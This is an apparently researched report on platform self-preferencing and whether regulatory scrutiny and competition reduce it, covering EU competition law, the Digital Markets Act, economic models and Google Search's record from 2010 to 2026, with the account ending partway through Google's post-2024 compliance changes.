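# Whether regulatory scrutiny and competition reduce platform self-preferencing: evidence from search, app stores and cloud

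## What self-preferencing is and how authorities respond to it

Self-preferencing occurs when a platform treats its own products or services more favourably than similar ones from third parties. The issue arises when a company runs a platform that other businesses depend on and also competes with those businesses there. For example, Google runs both a search engine and a hotel comparison service, and Apple sells a music subscription in its own app store. Bruegel (2022), a Brussels think tank, notes that large platforms are intermediaries between users and businesses. An intermediary with its own products to sell has a motive to promote them.

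Supermarkets face a similar choice when they divide shelf space between their own labels and manufacturers' brands. In *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA*, Peitz (2022) likens a listing on page two or three to a product in a dark corner of the shop. He suggests that the digital case may differ because of some platforms' size and power over users.

Self-preferencing became a prominent issue in June 2017, when the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, found that Google had abused its dominance in search by favouring its own price comparison service. The Commission ordered Google to treat rival comparison services like its own, which is known as the equal-treatment remedy. Regulators have since examined app stores, online marketplaces and cloud services, and the EU has banned one form of self-preferencing by statute.

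### Ranking, routing and access

*Ranking conduct* is how prominently the platform shows each service, including its position, size, images and filters. Someone who searches for a hotel may see the search engine's own hotel listings at the top of the page, with photographs and a date picker, and links to rival travel sites as plain text further down. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes this pattern in Google's shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. Many rivals are *vertical search services*, which search for one kind of thing, such as products, flights or hotels.

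*Routing conduct* concerns which service receives a user's query, click or payment. For example, an app store's *anti-steering rule* stops a game developer from pointing players to cheaper extra lives on its website, so the payment goes through the store and the store takes its commission. Default settings also route users, and a common remedy is the *choice screen*, which makes users pick a browser or search engine from a list.

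*Access conduct* covers the technical terms, contract terms and prices on which rivals may use the platform. A cloud provider that also sells database software can charge customers more to run it on a rival's cloud than on its own. Cloud providers may also charge an *egress fee* for moving data out of their clouds. This is self-preferencing only in a loose sense, since the provider may charge the fee wherever the data goes, but it makes combining a rival's service with the provider's own more expensive.

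The categories overlap. Peitz gives the example of a marketplace that ranks sellers higher if they buy its delivery service. The platform uses the ranking it shows shoppers to favour a service it sells to sellers.

### Good reasons and bad ones

A search engine that answers "pizza near me" with a map is probably giving people what they want, and building its own map may be the easiest way to keep it fast and accurate. In *Antitrust Unchained*, a white paper sceptical of new bans, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that vertical integration (one firm operating at two stages of the same business) often improves efficiency and cuts transaction costs, and that the risks of self-preferencing differ little from those of integration in general.

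The same white paper describes the two strategies that worry regulators. In *defensive leveraging*, a platform shuts out rivals who might threaten its core business. In *offensive leveraging*, it uses its power in the core business to take over a neighbouring market. Peitz adds that if a platform hides superior offers from third parties, sellers have less reason to make them.

Outsiders can rarely tell a company's motive from a page layout, and the company holds most of the data that could settle the question. When Google changed its European results in September 2026 so that rivals such as Expedia or Booking.com could appear before its own services, it warned that users would get a worse product (Mehta, *Google Search is being forced to change*, 2026). Every figure behind that warning came from Google (Stanciuc, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, 2026). Economists still dispute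 whether bans on self-preferencing leave users better off.

### Competition law and fixed duties

Authorities have two kinds of legal tool, the first of which is competition law. Under it, a dominant company may favour itself unless doing so is an abuse, which the authority must prove. To do this, the authority defines a market, shows that the company dominates it, and examines the conduct and its likely effects. ICLE stresses that unequal treatment is not in itself an offence and that enforcers must weigh all the circumstances of the case. This process is slow, and the investigation behind the 2017 Google decision took seven years.

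The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) replaces much of that inquiry with a list of duties. It applies to *gatekeepers*, companies that the Commission has designated because they control an important gateway between businesses and users. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it meets certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers have six months after designation to comply, and the first had to do so by March 2024.

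Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing. A gatekeeper may not treat its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from a third party in ranking or in the related crawling and indexing, and the conditions it applies to ranking must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Ranking means relative prominence however the platform presents it, so it includes the single answer a voice assistant reads out.

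In its July 2026 decision on Google Search, the Commission applied this article as a three-part test, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The test is met if Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks, and Google treats its own service more favourably. The Commission does not have to show harm. Services count as similar if they perform similar tasks, whereas a competition case might require that users regard them as substitutes.

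Whether a platform is self-preferencing therefore depends largely on what counts as a distinct service. Alphabet, Google's parent company, argued that search results can take any form, including direct answers, so its special units are part of search. The Commission replied that a unit becomes a separate service once users can do more with it than search, such as compare offers by price and dates. By that reasoning, the solitaire game that appears when someone types "play solitaire" is also a distinct Google service.

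Article 6(5), which bans self-preferencing in rankings, has no exception for quality. It also has no equivalent of the exception in Article 6(7), on access to operating system features, which lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary steps to protect the integrity of its system. A company that wants to defend a layout on grounds of quality therefore has to argue, as Alphabet did, that the layout is part of the search engine.

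The DMA's ban on self-preferencing applies only to rankings, as *Self-Preferencing Practices and Their Future After the DMA* (2024) notes. Other articles require gatekeepers to let developers promote outside offers free of charge (Article 5(4)), offer choice screens (6(3)) and give business users fair terms of access to app stores and search engines (6(12)). The DMA can cover cloud computing, but its duties bind only the services that the Commission names when it designates a company. In September 2023 the Commission named eight Alphabet services, but not the company's cloud business. Ordinary competition law still applies.

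### The ladder of scrutiny

*Scrutiny* means official attention that can lead to sanctions, from opening an inquiry to supervising an order. It escalates in a fairly regular sequence, though authorities skip steps and companies sometimes settle. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the decision on Google Search, gives dates for most of the steps.

A case usually starts with a complaint. Under the DMA, any competitor, business user or end user can report a gatekeeper to the Commission or to a national authority, and neither has a duty to follow up. If the Commission takes up the matter, it *opens an investigation*, as it did for Google Search on 25 March 2024, eighteen days after the duties took effect. It can then demand documents, data and explanations of algorithms. *Formal charges* follow, in which the authority tells the company what it believes it did wrong and invites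 a reply. Competition lawyers call these charges a statement of objections, and the DMA equivalent is preliminary findings, which Alphabet received on 19 March 2025.

At this point or earlier, a company may offer *commitments*, which are changes of conduct meant to settle the case and are not always legally binding. In competition cases the Commission often accepts them and closes the case without finding an infringement. Under the DMA, however, it can make commitments binding only during an inquiry into systematic non-compliance, which the Act presumes after three decisions against the company in eight years. In a first case the two sides can only talk, as the Commission and Alphabet did in ten meetings.

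Authorities can fine a platform for past conduct and order it to stop. Under the DMA, a fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence within eight years. An order to stop is a *conduct remedy*, which requires a company to change its behaviour, unlike a fine or a break-up. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Alphabet and ordered it to stop in the same decision, almost 28 months after opening a case that the Act says it should try to finish in twelve. Alphabet could choose how to comply, either by giving similar rivals the same prominence or by taking that prominence away from its own services.

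If a company disobeys, the authority can impose a *periodic penalty*, which accrues for each day or week of delay. The Act caps this penalty at 5% of average daily turnover for each day, though the Commission's press release on the Google decisions loosely describes the maximum as 5% of total worldwide turnover. On Alphabet's 2025 turnover of about €356.5 billion, the cap is roughly €49 million a day, so ten days at the maximum would exceed the €460 million fine for search. The Commission has to take a further decision before the penalty can start.

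*Private damages* tend to come last, when rivals sue for what they lost. In July 2026 a Stockholm court ordered Google to pay PriceRunner, a price comparison site owned by Klarna, about SEK 14.3 billion (€1.3 billion) before interest. The abuse began in the United Kingdom in January 2008, more than eighteen years before the award, according to the Patent and Market Court's *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026). Google disagrees with the judgment and may appeal. A Berlin court has also held Google liable to Idealo, a German comparison site, in a case that Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog describes as a German record.

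The DMA also provides for *specification proceedings*, which are separate from the ladder. In these, the Commission spells out how a gatekeeper should carry out a duty without judging whether it has broken one, so no fine can follow. The European Commission (2026) used them to set the terms on which Google must share search data and open Android to rival AI services.

### From changed conduct to rivals' gains

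A fine or an order does not by itself show that anything improved for the businesses that complained. A claim of success needs separate evidence that the platform changed its conduct, that users or customers responded, and that rivals gained. For ranking conduct, researchers can estimate the *rank differential*, which is how much better the platform's own products rank than others with similar observed features. They can measure the response of users or customers by clicks, downloads or switching between providers, and rivals' gains by traffic, sales or new entry.

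The Swedish case shows how a visible change in a platform's conduct can fail to end self-preferencing. After the 2017 decision, Google turned its shopping box into an auction in which rival comparison services could buy places. But users hardly ever clicked the links that identified the rivals, and unpaid traffic to rival services stayed low while traffic through Google's box kept growing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*, a legal commentary on the judgment. The court relied partly on independent studies for these findings because Google declined to produce its own traffic figures. It concluded that the box was still, in substance, Google's own comparison service and that the abuse had continued.

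Favouritism can also shift from a practice or surface under scrutiny to one that is not, which is called *displacement*. For instance, a platform might stop ranking its own links first but give them larger pictures. Someone who measured only the order of the links would record an improvement. The DMA forbids gatekeepers from undermining their obligations through interface design, but a regulator still has to notice the shift.

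The Commission need not prove harm under the DMA, so a decision that a gatekeeper has broken Article 6(5) is evidence about its conduct but provides little information about users' clicks or rivals' revenue. Claimants in damages cases must prove loss, which makes those judgments unusually informative about financial harm.

### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a platform changes its results page after a fine, and over the next year a rival's share of clicks rises from 10% to 14%. The fine may have caused the whole rise, but the rival may also have improved its site, or the platform may have been planning a redesign anyway. Similarly, an investigation may have helped a rival whose share stayed flat, if that share would otherwise have fallen.

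A control group helps to separate these possibilities. It is a set of countries, products or companies that resembles the one under scrutiny but did not face the same pressure. If the rival's share also rose from 10% to 13% in countries where the platform left its page alone, then only one of the four points is plausibly due to the change:

(14 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 1 percentage point

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the intervention. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand.

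Good control groups are hard to find when studying platforms. If a company changes its product worldwide after a European order, no country is left unaffected, so comparing Europe with other countries will understate the order's effect. Companies also respond early, as Google did when it tested new layouts before the July 2026 decision. A study that used the decision date as its starting point would include part of that response in its baseline. Google also had to meet all its DMA duties on the same day, 7 March 2024, so a later rise in a rival's traffic could reflect the ranking rules, the choice screens or both.

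The Stockholm court faced the same difficulty in deciding what PriceRunner would have earned if Google had obeyed the law. Each side proposed an account of what would have happened, and the court accepted neither, because the abuse had lasted too long, the technology had changed too much, and the Commission had acknowledged that Google could have ended the infringement in more than one lawful way. The court took the framework of PriceRunner's expert, replaced his assumptions with its own and arrived at about a quarter of the sum claimed.

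## Theory: when a threat of sanctions or a rival should change a platform's conduct

To judge whether pressure changed a platform's conduct, it helps to know what the platform would have done without it. A platform that favours its own services earns more from each user who stays, but its results get worse and some users leave. Sanctions are a further deterrent, and good rivals make it easier for users to leave.

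### A simple model of bias

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real company. A platform chooses a degree of bias x, from 0 (it treats rivals like itself) to 1 (it favours its own services as much as it can). The number of users is

N = 1 − s·x

where s measures how readily users leave when results get worse, so a high s means strong competition. Each user brings in a profit of a without bias. Bias adds m·x to that, where m is the margin on the platform's own services. The platform also expects a sanction of k for each unit of bias, so its total profit is

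N·(a + m·x) − k·x

Profit peaks at the point where a little more bias would gain the platform exactly as much as it costs. That point is

x* = (m − s·a − k) / (2·m·s)

The platform chooses 1 if the formula gives more than 1, and 0 if it gives less than 0. The table uses a = 1 and m = 2.

| Situation | s | k | Bias x* | Users | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition, no sanction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.56 |
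| Stronger competition, no sanction | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Weak competition, some sanction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Both kinds of pressure reduce bias, but neither removes it here. With s at 0.5, the expected sanction would have to reach 1.5 to bring bias to zero, which is more than the platform's profit without bias (1). A study could therefore find that a platform became less biased after an investigation but remained biased.

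The effect of a sanction also depends on how captive the users are. If s is only 0.25, the formula gives 1.75 without a sanction, so the platform chooses the maximum of 1. A sanction of 0.5 lowers the result to 1.25, and the platform still chooses 1. Only a sanction above 0.75 changes its choice. Weak sanctions can therefore have no effect on platforms whose users lack good alternatives, which are the platforms that worry authorities most.

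Competition affects a platform's conduct through s, which depends on more than the quality of rivals. Users also have to notice that the results have got worse and be able to switch easily. A rival search engine puts little pressure on ranking conduct if most people keep the default on their phone and never see what the results page left out.

Decarolis and Li (2026), in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, analyse a similar trade-off with sellers in place of users. In their model, a platform disadvantages sellers who use a rival's payment, delivery or advertising service. It can then charge more for its own service, but some sellers leave and it earns less from its core product. They find that self-preferencing can be profitable even when the platform's own service is worse than its rivals', as long as it is not too much worse. This contradicts an old argument from the Chicago school of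 economics that a dominant firm usually has no reason to exclude a more efficient competitor.

### Why the shape of a sanction matters

The model assumes that the sanction grows with the bias. If the authority instead charges the same fine for any bias, then with s at 0.5 the platform earns 1.56 with its preferred bias and 1 with none, so it stops favoring itself only if the expected fine exceeds 0.56. If it thinks it has an even chance of escaping the fine, the fine must be more than 1.12. A smaller fine does not change its conduct, because the platform saves nothing by being a little less biased.

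Acutt and Elliott (2001), in *Threat-based Regulation and Endogenously Determined Punishments*, reach a similar result for prices. In their model a monopolist sets a price, and a regulator may punish it in the next period. A fine that is certain and fixed in size does not change the price. The threat lowers the price if the chance of a fine, or its size, rises with the price.

Acutt and Elliott also tested a fine of 10% of revenue, which was the yearly maximum under British competition law. The chance of a fine rose in proportion to the price. The monopolist lowered its price only from 0.50 to 0.487, or to 0.480 if the penalty lasted for three periods. A much harsher penalty, equal to the square of the price, lowered it to 0.314. They expect real effects to be larger than the 10% example implies, because an investigation also creates uncertainty and can hurt a company's share price.

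### Conceding just enough

A company can also try to prevent intervention altogether. *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat* (Glazer and McMillan, 1992), the classic treatment, models a monopolist whose price legislators can see. Any legislator can propose a bill to regulate the firm, but doing so takes the legislator time and effort, K. The benefit of regulation, B, rises with the price. Each legislator would rather a colleague proposed the bill, so each proposes one only with some probability.

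Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates the result. With n legislators, the chance that at least one proposes a bill is

L = 1 − (K/B)^(n/(n−1))

With two legislators the exponent is 2. If the benefit of regulation is four times the cost of proposing it, the chance of regulation is 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. If the firm lowers its price until the benefit is only 1.25 times the cost, the chance falls to 36%. The firm gives up profit now to reduce the risk later, and stops cutting its price when the next cut would cost more than the extra safety is worth.

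Saglam extended the model to a firm whose costs the legislators do not know and simulated 100,000 combinations of its parameters. The threatened firm always charged less than the monopoly price. At medium and high production costs, it brought the chance of regulation close to zero. A higher cost of legislating made the firm cut its price further, which fits the formula, since each price cut then reduces the risk of regulation by more. By the same logic, a law that lowers the cost of enforcement need not produce more voluntary restraint.

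Nor does a more serious threat always bring a larger concession. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, model an industry that can cut pollution voluntarily to keep a campaign group from pushing for a law. The law would require a cut of 0.5. If the group's cost of campaigning is 0.05, their equations give the following results:

| Chance that the law passes | Voluntary cut needed to keep the group out | What the industry does |
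|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | Makes the cut |
| 50% | 0.40 | Concedes nothing |
| 80% | 0.44 | Makes the cut |

When the law has a 15% chance of passing, the group is easy to satisfy. At 80%, the law is so likely that the industry is better off voluntarily making a slightly smaller cut than the law would require. In between, satisfying the group costs a lot, and the industry prefers to risk the law.

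These models fit platforms imperfectly, partly because bias in a ranking is harder to observe than a price. Lyon and Maxwell also assume that the industry cannot undo its voluntary cut, but a platform can restore an old layout with a software update. Platforms' concessions may therefore last only as long as the threat does.

### What to expect from a platform under threat

If companies concede in order to avoid intervention, much of the effect of scrutiny should come before any fine or order. Some platforms will change enough that nobody opens a case against them. A researcher who counts only decisions will miss these changes.

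We should also expect compliance to be narrow. Lyon and Maxwell show that voluntary restraint benefits a firm only if it changes what the firm's opponent does next. A platform therefore has reason to change only the conduct that the authority is watching, in the countries and products that the case covers.

The same incentive can lead to displacement, in which the platform shifts its bias to a method that is not penalised. Suppose the platform in the first model can favour itself equally well through the order of results or the size of its pictures. It still wants a total bias of 0.75. If the authority penalises only the order, the platform can rank everyone fairly, put all 0.75 into the pictures and avoid any penalty, leaving rivals no better off. In practice the second method is usually less effective, so some of the bias should disappear.

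A platform may also *delay* changing its conduct, because favouring its own services can raise profits every day but a fine comes once, years later. In the 2026 Google Search decision, the fine was €460 million for about 28 months, or about €16 million a month, while Alphabet's turnover in 2025 was nearly €30 billion a month. Ignoring other costs, delay was profitable if self-preferencing added more than about 0.06% of turnover to Alphabet's profits, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

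The law allowed a fine of up to about €35.6 billion. According to PPC Land, the Commission set a lower fine partly because the decision was among the first under the DMA. A company that expects leniency for early cases has one more reason to wait before complying.

The periodic penalty could reach about €49 million a day, enough to match the whole fine in a little over nine days. That ceiling is roughly ninety times the fine's daily average over the period of the breach, about €0.53 million. Even if Alphabet saw only a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, its expected cost for each day of delay after the deadline would be about nine times that average.

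In the model, k is low during the investigation and rises sharply once there is an order with a deadline, so the theory predicts slow change for years and rapid change around the deadline. k rises less if the company doubts that the Commission would take the further decision needed to impose the penalty, or if it can argue for months about whether its new design complies. Damages claims raise the expected cost throughout. The Stockholm court's award to PriceRunner, which concerned Google's older conduct in price comparison, was more than twice the DMA fine for search.

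### Why neutral rankings might backfire

A platform that has to rank neutrally may change its prices and fees in response, and the sellers on it may change theirs. Some economists argue that these reactions can leave consumers worse off.

Zou and Zhou (2023), in *Self-preferencing and Search Neutrality in Online Retail Platforms*, model a shop that sells its own product alongside an outside seller's and takes a percentage commission from that seller. Some shoppers are more likely to want the shop's product and others the outside seller's. They see both prices at once, but they have to click on a product to learn whether it suits them. Only the second result takes any effort to look at.

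The second-placed seller has to give shoppers a reason to click on its result, and the obvious one is a low price. Suppose a product that suits the shopper is worth 1 to her, and the first result does not suit her. In the model, the chance that she clicks on the second is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its price. The seller's expected revenue from her is then proportional to p·(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 0.5. A seller in first place with no competitor could charge up to 1, because the shopper would look at its product anyway.

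Without a neutrality rule, the platform ranks the outside seller's product second for most shoppers. The seller cuts its price to attract clicks, and the platform has to compete with that price. With the rule, each product comes first for the shoppers most likely to want it. Neither seller then gains much by cutting its price for the other's customers, so both charge more. Zou and Zhou find that consumers are worse off if enough of them prefer the outside seller's product. If enough prefer the platform's own product, the platform earns more under the rule.

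They also find that neutral rankings can deter entry in the long run. An outside seller is useful to the platform partly because it gives shoppers more options. Under neutral rankings few shoppers look past the first result, so the seller is worth less to the platform. The platform may then raise its commission so much that the seller stays away. This happens when the seller's cost of entry is neither very low nor very high.

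*Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that demotes outside sellers to limit how many join, because additional sellers take business from its own products. If a law forbids this, the platform limits entry by raising its commission instead. The higher commission raises every outside seller's costs, so retail prices rise.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the effect of banning a platform from demoting other sellers depends on how many products the platform itself sells. If it sells few, it raises its commission only a little, more sellers join than before the ban, and overall welfare can improve. If it sells many, it raises the commission so sharply that fewer sellers join than before the ban.

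Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, writes that recent theory rarely finds conditions under which a marketplace's self-preferencing does harm. Katz, in the *Review of Industrial Organization*, argues that the effects vary too much to justify a blanket ban and that authorities should examine each case on its facts.

### How far the backfire argument reaches

Zou and Zhou say their result on prices depends on two assumptions, that shoppers see prices before they click and that the platform personalises its rankings. If shoppers could not see prices first, a low price would not attract clicks to the second result. If everyone saw the same ranking, only one product could come first, and a neutrality rule would not give each seller its own group of likely buyers. Their main results held when they instead ranked products by expected value to the shopper, which takes price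 into account and so rewards low prices.

Both assumptions are reasonable for a large online shop but fit other platforms less well, since many apps are free to download and an ordinary link to a travel site often shows no price. The results on commissions also apply unevenly. An app store could raise its commission, whereas Google takes none on sales by the sites in its ordinary search results. Article 6(12) of the DMA partly limits such increases by requiring fair terms of access to app stores and search engines, but it does not cover online marketplaces.

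The predicted effect of self-preferencing on consumers also depends on how a model assumes sellers compete. *Self-Preferencing by Platforms*, a review of the theory by Kittaka, Sato and Zennyo (2023), describes work by de Cornière and Taylor on an intermediary that steers customers to a seller it owns. If sellers compete on price, the favoured seller charges more and consumers lose, but if they compete by investing in quality, the favoured seller invests more and consumers may gain.

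Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, make the main theoretical case for a conduct rule. They compare banning self-preferencing with banning platforms from selling their own products at all, and find that banning platforms' own products can hurt consumers. As Kittaka and colleagues explain, a ban on self-preferencing restores price competition and lowers prices as long as the platform keeps its marketplace open. If the platform's own products are so valuable that it would rather close the marketplace, the ban may not benefit consumers.

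That model assumes that the platform hides a better product completely, so shoppers never learn that it exists. Ranking the product lower does less damage, so the benefit of banning that practice should be smaller. *Self-Preferencing in E-Commerce Marketplaces* (Long and Amaldoss, 2024) studies a milder practice, in which a platform favours its own brand in the sponsored listings that sellers pay for, and also finds that it hurts consumers.

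Decarolis and Li offer some evidence from website display advertising that a rule can backfire. In 2021 the French competition authority found that Google had used its dominant ad server, the software publishers use to manage advertising space, to favour its own tool for selling that space. Google promised to share auction data equally with rival tools. After the June 2022 deadline, revenue and the number of advertisers fell on major French sites compared with a synthetic control group (a weighted mix of unaffected sites used to estimate what would have happened otherwise).

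They attribute the decline to a remedy that encouraged publishers to use rival tools but ignored advertisers. They estimate that French advertisers got about ten times more value from publishers that used Google's tools, and calculate that raising the relative value of rival tools to advertisers by less than 1% would have offset the loss in France. They do not conclude that authorities should leave self-preferencing alone, because in their model a platform that takes over the neighbouring market completely can do severe long-run harm to both buyers and sellers.

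## Google Search: what each intervention changed, 2010 to 2026

The theory predicts that a platform will concede little during an investigation, change quickly once an order sets a deadline, and keep its changes narrow. Google Search has the longest record for testing this. The European Commission opened its first investigation of Google's rankings in November 2010, and in September 2026 Google was still rearranging its European result pages to satisfy the Commission.

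### The American inquiry and three European offers

From 2007 Google put boxes with results from its own shopping, map and travel services on its main results page, which led to the early cases in the United States and Europe. Specialist sites such as Foundem, a small British price comparison service, complained that Google was also pushing their links far down the page.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its inquiry into this conduct on 3 January 2013 without taking action. The commissioners concluded that Google had introduced the boxes mainly to improve its results, even if some rivals lost traffic. In summer 2012, the agency's staff had advised against suing over rankings, although they wanted to sue over other practices.

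Google made two concessions in a letter to the FTC. For five years, it would let websites keep their reviews and other content out of Google's own vertical services without disappearing from ordinary results. It would also drop contract terms that made it hard for advertisers to manage campaigns on Google and rival platforms together. Both concessions concerned access, and Google promised nothing about rankings. Google had switched its American product listings from free to paid in the autumn of 2012, while the FTC was still investigating.

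In Europe Google tried to settle. It made three offers of commitments, each of which would have bound it for five years.

| Date | What Google offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Label its own vertical results and show links to three rivals nearby | Rivals replied that few users would click the links, and the Commission asked for more |
| October 2013 | Make the rival links larger, with logos and some text | The Commission again found the offer too weak |
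| February 2014 | Show three rivals in a way comparable to Google's own service, with an auction for the places wherever Google charged merchants | The competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, first supported it and then dropped it in September 2014 after rivals objected |

Each offer improved on the one before, as one would expect from a company looking for the smallest concession that would end the case. None took effect, so four years of European scrutiny had produced no binding change in Google's rankings. The rivals who opposed the last offer objected in particular to paying Google for places, but three years later Google built its response to the Commission's order around a similar auction.

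### The 2017 decision

Margrethe Vestager, who succeeded Almunia in November 2014, gave up on a settlement. In April 2015 the Commission sent Google formal charges, which covered only price comparison. On 27 June 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion.

The Commission found that Google placed its own comparison service, with pictures, at or near the top of the results page, while its ranking algorithms demoted rival comparison services. Google never applied those algorithms to its own service. On average, even the best-placed rival appeared only on the fourth page of results, while the first page received about 95% of clicks.

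The Commission also measured changes in traffic, because competition law required it to show likely effects. Since the abuse began, visits to Google's comparison service had risen 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. Traffic to some rivals had suddenly fallen by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany, and the Commission said other factors could not explain these drops.

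Google had 90 days to end the abuse or face a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The equal-treatment remedy required Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display rival comparison services as it used for its own. The Commission let Google decide how to comply.

Google met the deadline by changing its shopping results on 28 September 2017 in all thirteen countries that the decision covered. The order did not apply to hotels, flights or local businesses, so Google could leave its boxes for those services unchanged.

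### How the auction for shopping places works

Google opened the shopping box to rival comparison services through an auction. It still used the system in 2026, when the Commission examined it again, and PPC Land describes the steps. For a shop that sells headphones, they are as follows:

1. The shop cannot bid for a place itself. It passes its product list to a comparison service, which may be Google Shopping or a rival, and pays that service.
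2. The comparison service decides which of the shop's offers to bid on.
3. Google discards ads that fall below its thresholds for relevance and quality. If enough remain to fill a box, they compete in an auction.
4. Google compares the finished box with the text ads it could show instead, and shows the box only if it would perform better.
5. When someone clicks on an ad, Google charges the comparison service, which may pass the cost on to the shop.

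Most people who click an ad never visit the comparison service that placed it, because the standard ad, labelled "Shop now", links to the shop. A second type, labelled "Compare offers", links to the comparison service, but the Commission found that it filled an insignificant fraction of the places. Ads for a comparison site as a whole appear only after the user presses a "Comparison Sites" button above the box.

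A comparison site needs visitors, who can look at other offers there and may return directly next time. A service that only places "Shop now" ads works more like an advertising agency for shops.

The auction also sends much of the value of each click to Google. Suppose a shop pays €0.50 per visitor and the winning bid is €0.40. A rival that wins pays Google €0.40 and keeps €0.10. If Google Shopping wins at the same price, Google as a whole receives the full €0.50. Google responded by running Google Shopping as a separate unit that must pay for its bids from its own revenue. That should stop the unit from outbidding rivals at a loss, but rivals still pay most of what they earn to the company they compete with.

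In November 2019, more than forty comparison services wrote to the Commission that the auction was not working. Google cites participation, which it says rose from seven services to 1,550 by late 2025. Both claims can be right, because a comparison service can place thousands of ads without drawing many visitors to its own site.

The Commission told a Swedish court that it had never taken a position on whether the auction complied, though it had kept telling Google what further changes it wanted, according to Wolters Kluwer. It had also taken the coming Digital Markets Act into account in its monitoring. Google therefore never faced the periodic penalty, and as the years passed it had good reason to doubt that it ever would.

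### The Stockholm judgment on the years after 2017

PriceRunner sued Google in Stockholm in February 2022. The judgment of 1 July 2026 (PMT 1860-22) examines in detail whether the auction ended the abuse.

For conduct before the redesign, up to 27 September 2017, the Commission's decision bound the court, because EU law does not allow national courts to contradict such decisions. PriceRunner had to prove every element of the abuse for the period from 28 September 2017 to the end of 2023, from the definition of the market to the absence of a justification. The court started from the Commission's findings and asked whether the evidence showed that anything important had changed.

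It found that little had changed. Google's product results still appeared in a distinct box at the top of the page. The box met the Commission's 2017 definition of a comparison service, and users treated it as one. Google confirmed that it had not materially changed the algorithms that demoted rivals. As the introduction explained, unpaid traffic to rivals had stayed low while traffic through Google's box grew.

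Google's confirmation about the algorithms is the strongest of these points. The Commission had found that Google abused its position by both promoting its own shopping service and demoting rivals, and the auction addressed only the promotion. The traffic figures are less conclusive, because shoppers going straight to Amazon would also have reduced visits to comparison sites. PriceRunner's losses are also weak evidence about the auction, because Google says the company chose not to buy shopping ads.

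Google also pointed out that the Commission had not objected. The court replied that the Commission had been waiting for the new law, so its silence was not approval.

The Patent and Market Court awarded damages separately for each country, in local currency. Brick Court Chambers' *Klarna awarded some $2 billion for Google Shopping abuse* (2026), a note from the barristers' chambers of one of PriceRunner's lawyers, gives the totals in pounds:

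| Market | Period | Damages before interest | Total with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2009 to December 2023 | £950 million | About £1.2 billion |
| Sweden | November 2013 to December 2023 | Just over SEK 1 billion | About £119 million |
| Denmark | November 2013 to December 2023 | DKK 675 million | About £106 million |

The finding about the auction lengthened the compensation periods. The years after the redesign make up about 42% of the British period and 61% of the Swedish and Danish one.

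PriceRunner also lost parts of its case. It had brought its claim for 2008 too late under English law. The court rejected its claim for losses that continued after 2023 because PriceRunner had only assumed, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the abuse ended on 31 December 2023. Since it won only part of what it asked for, PriceRunner had to pay about €7.5 million towards Google's legal costs.

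A Berlin court ordered Google in November 2025 to pay about €465 million to Idealo, which had asked for at least €3.3 billion, and €107 million to Producto, which runs the German review site Testberichte.de. Google said it would appeal and that its 2017 changes had worked. Google needs the appeal court's permission to appeal against the Swedish award. After the DMA fine in July 2026, more companies were preparing claims, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026).

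Google's appeals against the 2017 decision took seven years. The EU's General Court upheld nearly all of the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

### The first changes under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA extended the ban on self-preferencing from price comparison to every distinct service that Google ranks on its results page. Google again had changes ready when the DMA's duties took effect on 7 March 2024. Oliver Bethell, a legal director at Google, wrote in a blog post, *An update on our compliance with the DMA* (2024), that the company had made more than 20 modifications to European search. It gave comparison sites free units for flights, hotels and shopping, removed a feature that showed flight information, and made some of its maps less interactive.

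Rivals still had less prominence than Google's own services. PPC Land gives several examples from the Commission's later decision:

- A comparison site could have an enhanced listing. Google's own product results also opened a preview page with prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies, and had a dedicated tab at the top of the page.
- A vertical search service could appear in the new tab for comparison sites only if it met Google's conditions and Google added it to an internal list.
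- Google removed links to its own map service from the results but kept buttons for directions and addresses, which opened Google Maps. Rival services had no comparable link to their own maps.

Google then left these arrangements unchanged for more than two years. In its March 2025 compliance report, it told the Commission that the March 2024 measures were sufficient and that it had not changed them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026). It gave the same answer in its March 2026 report.

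Google says it submitted more than 40 possible solutions on self-preferencing alone during that time. In November 2024 Bethell described one proposal to show users two equally formatted units, one linking to comparison sites and the other directly to suppliers such as hotels. In February 2026 Google planned to test a page that showed the top-ranked vertical search services by default, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Test Showing Vertical Search Services In EU* (2026). The site's editor was puzzled because he thought Google had been testing such formats for a couple of years.

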